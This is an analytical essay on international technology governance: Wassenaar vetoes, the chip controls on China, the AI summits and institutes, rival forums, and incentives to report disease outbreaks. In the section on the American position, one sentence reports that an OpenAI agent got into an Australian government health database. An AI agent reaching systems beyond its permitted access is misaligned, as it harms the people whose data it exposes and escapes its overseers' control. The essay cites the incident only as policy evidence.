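After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments tried to cut it off from advanced technology, and Russia began to veto additions to the Wassenaar list. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* notes that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology. The Dutch trade minister expected it to also block controls on advanced chipmaking machines. Russia also kept Montenegro out of the arrangement, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. The other members cannot expel Russia, because the rules contain no procedure for expulsion and any decision would need Russia's consent.

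These vetoes are politicisation in the strict sense, because Russia had an interest in blocking the items whether or not they were militarily sensitive. Members still agreed on minor changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists revised entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and paragliders, and the removal of some underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

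The other members responded by writing the blocked items into their national laws. During 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and several others adopted or widened controls on technologies such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. In September the United States gave other countries an incentive to do the same when it began letting companies export 24 controlled technologies without individual licences to countries with equivalent controls. Not every country qualified for every technology. Eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls by then.

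Under EU law, the European Commission could add an item to the common EU control list only if member states had accepted it within an international regime. At least seven member states had therefore passed their own lists, which differed in wording and coverage, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes. Because goods move freely inside the EU, an exporter could send an item to a member state that did not control it and ship it abroad from there. In May 2025 all 27 governments told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar had never adopted them. The Commission used this declaration to add the items to the common list in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025).

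Russia's veto therefore delayed the controls and produced a patchwork of rules, but it did not prevent them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states adopted items that members had proposed and discussed at Wassenaar, so the meetings still helped states work out what to control. Although the consensus rule gave Russia a veto, the others could easily act without it because it exports little of the equipment in question. In the chip trade, by contrast, the United States needed its allies' cooperation.

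### Chips and the machines that make them

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. It could control the chips largely by itself, because American companies, above all Nvidia, design them. But it needed help from the Netherlands and Japan to control the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment.

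All three countries stood to lose a lot of business in China. In 2024 China still accounted for more than a third of sales at ASML, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip equipment. If the United States had acted alone, its companies would have lost orders, some of which Dutch and Japanese competitors could have filled. According to CSIS, European governments also worried that openly targeting China would provoke it and put their trade and investment at risk.

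The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. The Netherlands announced its controls in March, and Japan's restrictions on 23 types of equipment took effect in July. Neither country's rules named China as the target. The three governments agreed within months, whereas adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years.

In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that a Chinese manufacturer had made on older lithography machines. That October the United States, the largest partner, unilaterally extended its own controls to two older generations of ASML equipment, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) recounts. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign products that contain American parts or technology. Europeans objected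 to similar claims in CoCom's time, and some called them "technological imperialism". In September 2024 the Netherlands put the older machines under its own licensing system, which restored Dutch control over the decision but gave the United States most of what it wanted.

Under President Trump the United States has kept or expanded most controls on China, but it has also used them in bargaining. In late 2025, as part of a trade truce, it suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies, and China suspended some of its controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. According to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), the US suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless the government extends it. In December 2025 Trump also said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which the earlier rules had barred, to approved Chinese customers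 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

Such deals make it harder to ask other countries to align their controls. A Dutch minister who tells ASML to forgo sales for security reasons needs some assurance that Washington will not trade away its own controls. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in June 2026 that the US Commerce Department had reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings in 2025. SIPRI also described a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would have the government work with partner states to apply American restrictions to their exports of chipmaking equipment. Some American observers thought this would fail unless the United States began negotiating seriously with its partners again.

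The main new group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026, when the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. The founding declaration is not binding, so no member has to refuse a sale. To help members, the State Department plans to spend between $1 million and $50 million on each of three projects for a system that would verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting in Panama's ports. That may attract members, but it does not stop a member from selling to China if it would rather do so.

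### China's objection and its own controls

China says countries use export controls to serve their own rivalries. At the UN it has accused the supplier groups of unduly restricting exports that developing countries need for peaceful purposes, and has called for a different system. Several developing states have made similar complaints. The suppliers reply that the groups' lists apply to all destinations and are meant to prevent the spread of weapons. They also say that advanced chips would strengthen the Chinese military.

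This is a reasonable defence of Wassenaar but only a partial defence of the chip controls. SIPRI gives two American aims for the chip controls: denying China military capabilities and keeping the United States ahead in technology. China's complaint is about the second. Selling exemptions for a share of the revenue further weakens the security argument. But China's own conduct undermines its complaint. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American controls and tariffs, and it has used export controls against Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. It also justifies these measures on national security grounds. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI technologies as well.

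### What a supplier group for AI would face

A narrow group such as the three chip suppliers can decide quickly, but those it shuts out have a strong reason to build their own supply. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national aim by 2015, before the controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips and machines that they might otherwise have considered inferior. Those sales help to pay for improvements, and as Chinese products improve, the suppliers have less to withhold. Admitting China to the supplier groups might give it a stake in their rules, but would also give it a veto. SIPRI suggests reviewing the applications China made to three of the groups in the 2000s, which stalled because members distrusted its record on proliferation.

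Belfield's plan to deny advanced chips to states without certified AI rules relies on the same kind of agreement among suppliers. It has one advantage over CoCom in that so few companies can make the chips and the machines that produce them. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, whereas a Soviet buyer could try toolmakers in half a dozen Western countries. But China has more to withhold in return than the Soviet Union did, because it can cut off minerals that the suppliers' own industries depend on.

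Controlling the models themselves would be harder. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can then copy them without going through customs. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of the strongest models. If a Western group refused to export a dangerous model while a Chinese developer published a comparable one, the group's members would be in the same position as the Cyril Bath Company. Including China in the group could close this gap, but under a consensus rule China could block any control it disliked. The others could not get round its veto as they got round Russia's, because they would need China, as a supplier, to apply the control too.

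## AI summits, safety institutes and rival organisations

Chip suppliers that could not rely on the Wassenaar Arrangement made their own agreements, and governments have done something similar for AI as a whole. Since 2023, they have set up a series of summits, a network of testing institutes, a treaty under a European body and a Chinese-led organisation, in addition to the UN's panel and dialogue. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of bodies with overlapping subjects and members, none of which has authority over the others.

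### The main forums

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed a declaration there that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits, and the agenda gradually widened from safety to include the economic benefits of AI.

| Forum | Members or signatories | Output | Binding force |
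|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | None |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU; 16 companies | Companies promised safety frameworks, and ministers promised to work on risk thresholds | Voluntary |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
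| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 states | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | None |
| Network of safety institutes, since November 2024 | Nine states and the EU at its launch | Shared methods for testing models | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process, since 2023 | Seven states and the EU | Code of conduct for developers and a framework for reporting on it | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day | Treaty on AI, human rights and democracy | Binding on states that ratify it |
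| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 states, led by China | Agreement to found the organisation | A treaty, but without clear commitments on AI |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on a list of 10 November | Promises on testing, shutdown and incident alerts | Voluntary |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the only one of these texts that creates legal duties about the use of AI. But its convention exempts national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, which build the frontier models. While the convention was still a draft, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) warned in *Global AI governance* that states usually ratify such treaties slowly, and that countries with no part in drafting earlier ones had refused to join them.

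The safety institutes are government offices that test AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit, and a year later ten members formed a network. Several institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

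The new names suited the Trump administration, which associated "safety" with rules that would hold American companies back. But testing continued. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. An executive order in June created a separate, voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the scheme and gave the centre's parent agency only a consultative role.

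The Hiroshima process began while Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The G7 updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at their summit in June.

### Who declined to sign, and why

China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China among the signatories.

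The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that over-regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain complained that the text did too little, with a spokesperson quoted by TVC News saying it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. In Seoul, governments and companies had agreed that the Paris meeting would define risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a model would require safeguards internationally. It defined none, and Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

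Britain's later conduct fits its explanation fairly well, though a government that wants to stay close to Washington might also find that explanation convenient. In November 2026, under a different prime minister, Britain signed the Paris Call, which deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, while the United States again did not sign.

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. Its signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results. Developers promise to maintain ways of shutting down their models, even during training, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with warnings about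 serious incidents.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, six states and ten companies, and invited others to join. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. The French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. It contains no common risk limits, two and a half years after governments promised in Seoul to work on them.

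The American refusal follows from a general opposition to global governance of AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It is less clear why China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence gives the companies that signed a reason to interpret their promises loosely, since a developer that delays a model for outside testing may lose customers to one that does not.

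### Choosing a forum

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the body most likely to give the answer one wants. The French and Canadian plan of 2018 for a scientific panel on AI is an early case. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and the plan's supporters then moved the negotiations to the OECD. In 2020 they launched the Global Partnership on AI with 15 founding members, including the United States. The move allowed the project to go ahead, but Roberts and colleagues judged in 2024 that the partnership had made little progress towards meaningful rules, and China was not a member.

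Powerful states are better than weak ones at moving an issue to a new forum, because others tend to follow them there. Cihon and colleagues give the example of intellectual property. Rich countries resisted attempts to deal with it in the UN's trade and development body, where poorer countries had more influence. They pushed it first to a specialised UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the developing countries' protests. Weaker parties sometimes succeed too. Campaigners against landmines gave up on slow talks in one UN forum and helped bring about a separate treaty banning the weapons.

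Companies can also choose among forums. Roberts and colleagues name four bodies that write technical standards for AI, including the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, and point out that a developer can follow whichever standard suits it. This does little harm when two standards are equally strict, but if one is less strict, the body that wrote it has an advantage in attracting users, and the stricter body may have to relax its own standard.

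### Duplicated mandates and competition for money

The Global Dialogue of July 2026 was one of three overlapping UN meetings in Geneva that week. ITU's AI for Good summit ran from 7 to 10 July and covered subjects including the testing of AI agents. ITU, UNESCO and two other UN bodies held a forum on the information society from 6 to 10 July. A few days earlier, ITU's head had helped to launch another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include presidents, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. All of UNESCO's members adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter of them were working with UNESCO to apply it.

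The agencies have a financial reason to stay in the field. UN budgets are shrinking, and UNESCO is due to lose its American contributions when the United States leaves again at the end of 2026. Governments and companies will still pay for work on AI, so an agency that left AI to another agency would lose one of its better ways to raise money. The UN as a whole would save money if one office did the work, but each secretariat has an incentive to keep its own programme. Cihon and colleagues observed that separate organisations must each hire machine-learning experts, who are scarce and expensive.

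The damage from this competition is harder to judge. Holding the Geneva meetings together at least spared small delegations a second journey. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends continuing to hold them together, with the UN's digital office in charge and safeguards against corporate influence. Duplication becomes more serious when two bodies' policies conflict. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, while the climate negotiations were trying to reduce such gases. Neither regime had authority over the other, and governments took almost three decades to resolve the conflict by amending the ozone treaty. No such conflict has appeared between the UN's AI programmes, probably because none of them makes binding rules.

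### States left out

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined which states had taken part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The initiatives included the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Only the G7 members (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had taken part in all seven. 118 states, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, had taken part in none.

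The figure slightly exaggerates their exclusion, because the sample included groups such as the G7 that limit their membership by design, and it left out UNESCO's recommendation. The gap has also narrowed since then, as all 193 UN members could attend the Global Dialogue, and the Paris and New Delhi summits had many more signatories than Bletchley. But the newcomers have mainly joined forums that make no demands on developers. Small groups still write most of the detailed texts, such as the Hiroshima code and the institutes' testing methods, and countries that took no part in a test have less reason to trust its results.

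Cost keeps some states away even when they are invited. Each forum requires diplomats, travel and someone who understands the subject. A small foreign ministry has to choose which forums to attend, while a large one can cover a dozen. Campaign groups have the same difficulty.

### China's organisation and the American alternative

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Its foreign minister and representatives of 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The organisation will be based in Shanghai.

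Chinese officials describe the organisation as a way to help countries build their own AI and close an "intelligence gap", and contrast it with exclusive clubs. The 118 states left out give this argument some force, and American policy has strengthened it. In the summer of 2026, the US government temporarily held back an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supplies, then wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models. Some companies were turning to Chinese models, which were cheaper or easier to get.

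It is less certain what members will receive from the organisation. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together a week after the signing thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that no Western state had joined and that China had so far helped other countries mainly by releasing open models, which anyone can use without joining. They also said that few African states took part, which is only partly right, because the ten that signed are less than a fifth of the continent's states but a third of all signatories. Since China proposed the organisation and will host it, it could easily come to favour Chinese companies and standards, though it is too new for there to be evidence of this.

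The United States objects that global governance would slow the industry and let other countries shape a technology on which national power depends. This is partly reasonable. In the General Assembly, states with no frontier developers can vote for rules that would not burden them, and American rivals can propose resolutions mainly to embarrass Washington. The United States accepts some international arrangements, but it avoids forums in which other states could outvote it or set rules for its companies. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 34 other states joined it in a statement favouring growth in AI. It has also pressed its allies to adopt its controls on chips.

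The weakness in this position is that other countries bear some of the risk. On the day of the Security Council meeting in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia cannot regulate how OpenAI tests its models in California, and the new voluntary American access scheme gives it no say either.

### One central body or many?

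The debate over whether AI needs a single organisation is older than most of these forums. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues compared the options using the history of trade, environmental and other regimes. They defined a central body as an umbrella organisation with authority over a whole set of AI issues, though they allowed for many intermediate degrees of centralisation.

The main argument for a central AI body is that it would have more authority. The WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. A central body would also be cheaper to run, and its meetings would be easier for poor states and campaigners to attend.

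A central international body for AI could take years to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and then waited another eight for it to take effect. A central body may also be unable to adapt when the problem changes. Lobbyists would need to capture only one institution, and its public failure could discredit later and better proposals.

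Securing wide membership can also mean imposing fewer legal obligations. Negotiators limited those in the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body would be useful but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended that governments monitor whether the existing bodies were organising themselves until it was clear which kind of central body was likely.

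Roberts and colleagues opposed centralisation more firmly. In their view, an AI organisation with real authority would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Governments broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone when they created the IAEA, but they have no such agreement about AI. A few specialised new bodies would be more feasible, but could divide authority even further. Roberts and colleagues preferred to strengthen the existing regime complex by aligning its members' goals, sharing information and creating a way to settle conflicts between them. When one forum stalls, states can still make progress in another. They cited climate policy after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when cities, companies and national governments began to act without waiting for a full global agreement. They conceded that governments and companies in such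 a system can easily break their promises.

The events of 2025 and 2026 support parts of both arguments. Central bodies moved faster than Cihon and colleagues feared. The UN panel published a report 22 months after states had agreed in principle to create it, and China took only a year to go from proposing a body to a signed agreement. But these were easy cases, because neither body can inspect a developer or impose a rule. A body with such powers would still have to overcome opposition from the governments that refused much weaker texts.

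The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules has also appeared, at least in one direction. More than 80 states could sign in New Delhi because the declaration required little of them. But shrinking the group has not been enough to produce stricter rules. The Paris Call began with six governments, most of them close partners, and is still voluntary. Strict rules would put the companies that signed at a disadvantage, because the signatories cannot bind those companies' competitors.

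Roberts and colleagues were right that forums can compensate for one another. After the 2025 Paris summit set no thresholds, governments still created the UN panel, the institutes kept testing models, and China and the United States reached a narrow arrangement on AI incidents. There are also signs of the coordination that Roberts and colleagues wanted. The updated Hiroshima framework comes with an effort to spread the OECD's way of classifying AI incidents, and the Paris Call gives the institutes' network a role in making test results comparable. But some of the experts Tanner and colleagues consulted feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together divide governance into two camps. Roberts and colleagues had seen the beginnings of such a division in 2024 and counted it among the disadvantages of fragmentation.

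Separating coordination problems from incentive problems makes much of this disagreement easier to settle. Agreeing on terms for incidents and a format for test results is a coordination problem, because states gain from using the same ones and few lose anything by adopting another state's version. Chatham House describes a proposal for the UN dialogue to connect existing initiatives in this way, as a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Costa Rica suggested a minimum set of shared definitions, risk categories and incident reporting by 2027. A regime complex can manage that without a central authority.

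Limits on frontier models are different, because the United States or China would give up an advantage by accepting them. Chatham House acknowledges that its preferred approach cannot bind either country. A central organisation could not bind them without their consent either, and Cihon and colleagues themselves warned that the real problem "may not be structural, but geopolitical".

### The calls of November 2026

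Guterres made the most ambitious of the recent proposals. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and back it with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on baselines for frontier systems, methods of verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that he said had earned trust because governments held them to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

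The Barbados summit also showed what many smaller states want in return. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of computing chips, paid for by governments, businesses and charities. Combining safety rules with access to technology could attract many of the 118, though not the United States or China. A similar bargain brought states into nuclear inspection. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

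A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham also offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute.

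Guterres, Burnham and the signatories of the Paris Call all want incident reports and independent checks. This may mean that aims are converging across the regime complex, or that three sets of officials are about to negotiate the same text. Burnham's choice of the G20 has a clear advantage, because the group includes both the United States and China and is small enough for serious bargaining. Roberts and colleagues had also suggested that the G20 could give the OECD a mandate for expert work on AI, as it had done on tax. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so the United States could block the compact or insist on a weaker one. The British institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, which the United States will host in Miami.

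## Disease outbreaks: why states delay bad news

Several of the November 2026 proposals would have AI developers and governments report serious incidents promptly. States have had a similar duty to report infectious diseases for more than a century. They have often broken it, because a country that reports an outbreak can lose trade and visitors within days.

### What states must report, and how fast

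The current rules are the International Health Regulations, a treaty that WHO members rewrote in 2005 and nearly every state has accepted. The previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever in its last decades, and the WHO could act only on official reports from governments. The 2005 text covers any event that might become a "public health emergency of international concern", including a chemical or radioactive release.

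Under an annex, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. States must report even a single case of a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. Before the 24 hours start, national officials have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and they cannot begin until local officials pass it on.

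The WHO may also use other sources, such as news reports, doctors' messages and other governments. The WHO has said that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from informal sources. It must ask the affected state to confirm these reports, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state turns down an offer of help, the WHO may tell other governments what it knows when the danger justifies it. But it can't send investigators into a country uninvited or penalise a government that hides an outbreak.

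The regulations also restrict how other states react. A state may go further than the WHO recommends only if scientific evidence supports the measure, and it must explain any serious interference with travel or trade within 48 hours. States face no penalty for breaking these rules either.

### When silence pays

Suppose a government learns of an outbreak that nobody abroad has noticed. To use invented numbers, if it reports the outbreak, it loses 10 from other countries' bans and gains 3 from foreign help and earlier control of the disease. That is a net loss of 7, although the warning is worth 40 to the rest of the world. If it keeps quiet and nobody finds out, it loses nothing beyond the harm the disease does anyway. If somebody does find out, it loses 10 from the same bans and another 2 in trust, or 12 in total.

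If the probability of discovery is *p*, a government that stays silent loses 12*p* on average. Reporting is the better choice only if 12*p* is greater than 7, so the probability of discovery has to be above about 58%. Changing the payoffs can lower this threshold.

| Arrangement | Result of reporting | Result of silence, if discovered | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
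| As above | −7 | −12 | 58% |
| Milder bans, costing any affected state 4 | −1 | −6 | 17% |
| Aid worth 5 for a state that reports | −2 | −12 | 17% |
| Milder bans only for a state that reports | −1 | −12 | 8% |

Milder travel bans best encourage states to report outbreaks when only the states that report receive them. But governments would find it hard to promise this, because a traveller from a country that reported its outbreak is as infectious as one from a country that hid it.

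The example treats a state as a single decision-maker, but hospital staff or city officials usually learn of an outbreak first. A mayor who reports one may lose office over it and gains little from protecting people abroad. The mayor may also be much less likely than the country to be caught hiding an outbreak.

### Evidence on barriers and delays

Countries that report outbreaks can lose trade and tourism. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted its food exports and tourists stayed away. A widely cited estimate puts Peru's losses at about $770 million. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government told the WHO at once. Within days Britain, the EU, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. South Africa's government complained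 that the restrictions punished the country for good science.

In *Domestic Politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2017), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop studied the barriers that states imposed during the 2009 influenza pandemic. About a quarter of the WHO's members went beyond its recommendations. Some banned pork, which does not spread the virus. Worsnop attributed the barriers to domestic politics, since a ban shows voters that the government is acting, whether or not it slows the disease.

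In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop analysed how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that states delayed both because they couldn't detect outbreaks and because they didn't want to announce them. International policy had concentrated on detection and paid for laboratories and training. Better laboratories alone may therefore not be enough, and Worsnop concluded that policy should also reduce the political and economic harm that states face when they report outbreaks.

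Researchers who compile this kind of data often have to estimate when an outbreak began. They also can't include outbreaks that governments hid successfully, which probably makes concealment look rarer than it is.

### SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19

China was the source of both outbreaks, one before and one after the reform of the regulations.

| | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known cases | Guangdong province, November 2002 | Wuhan, December 2019 |
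| How the WHO heard | Informal messages, by 10 February 2003 | A notice on a Wuhan health website and a post on a disease-alert service, 31 December 2019 |
| First official information to the WHO | 11 February 2003 | 3 January 2020 |
| The WHO's main alarm | Global alert, 12 March 2003 | Emergency declared, 30 January 2020 |

China had no treaty duty to report SARS because the old regulations did not cover the new disease. Ten days after China's first report, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted. China then dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339. The WHO's director-general,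 Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China and advised travellers to avoid several places, without clear legal authority. SARS killed 774 people before it died out that July.

At its members' request, the WHO commissioned an independent panel to reconstruct the start of COVID-19. The panel's report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), credits doctors in Wuhan with quickly spotting an unusual pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, which leaked. The WHO asked China about the outbreak on 1 January, and China replied two days later, missing the 24-hour deadline. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and on 20 January China confirmed that the disease spread between people.

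News of the outbreak reached the WHO much sooner than in 2003, largely because of the internet and the WHO's right to use unofficial sources. But local officials still had reasons to wait. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. The city's mayor later said on television that he had needed permission from higher authorities to disclose information.

The panel also blamed the WHO and other governments. It judged that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, when its expert committee first met, instead of eight days later, and could have warned earlier that the virus was probably spreading between people. Most governments then waited through February to see what would happen, despite the warning. The panel recommended that the WHO be able to publish information on outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice.

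### The WHO's dealings with China and the American exit

The WHO praised China's openness in January 2020. On 14 January it posted on social media that China had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", although one of its own experts said the same day that limited transmission was possible. In June, the Associated Press reported from recordings of internal meetings that WHO officials had been privately complaining that China gave them too little data.

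The praise went further than the evidence, but it had a practical reason. The WHO could not enter China or obtain data there without the government's consent, and Brundtland's public criticism in 2003 had come only after SARS had reached several countries. This is still mild politicisation in the strict sense, because the WHO's public account was closer to a member's interests than its staff's own assessment was. It did not stop the WHO from declaring an emergency. Evidence from China remained hard to obtain, and an expert group on the origin of the Covid-19 virus reported in 2025 that China had not supplied much of what the group had requested.

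President Trump thanked China for its transparency in late January 2020, but that spring he accused the WHO of helping China to mislead the world. In July he gave notice that the United States would leave the organisation. President Biden cancelled the notice in January 2021. Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office, in January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19, the size of American contributions and the "inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

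Part of that complaint is sound, but leaving did little to address it. The WHO lacked the power to compel China, and the American exit gives neither the WHO nor the United States a new way to learn about a Chinese outbreak. It also removed the WHO's largest donor. In 2025 the remaining members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

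Governments need samples of a virus as well as news of it, because laboratories use the samples to make tests and vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Indonesia had been giving away something valuable with no assurance of getting anything back.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025 without the United States, is meant to provide that assurance. Participating manufacturers would give the WHO quick access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. In return, they would get samples and genetic data through a common system.

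The members left the details of this exchange to an annex, with a deadline of May 2026. Developing countries wanted binding contracts requiring anyone who used the samples to share the benefits. Countries with large drug industries wanted faster access with fewer conditions. The agreement cannot open for signature until the members adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Even then, it would not compensate countries for trade bans, the main cost of reporting an outbreak early.

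### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The nearest thing to an outbreak alert for AI is a channel that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Days earlier, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The published terms are shorter and vaguer. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". Both texts also provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting in November.

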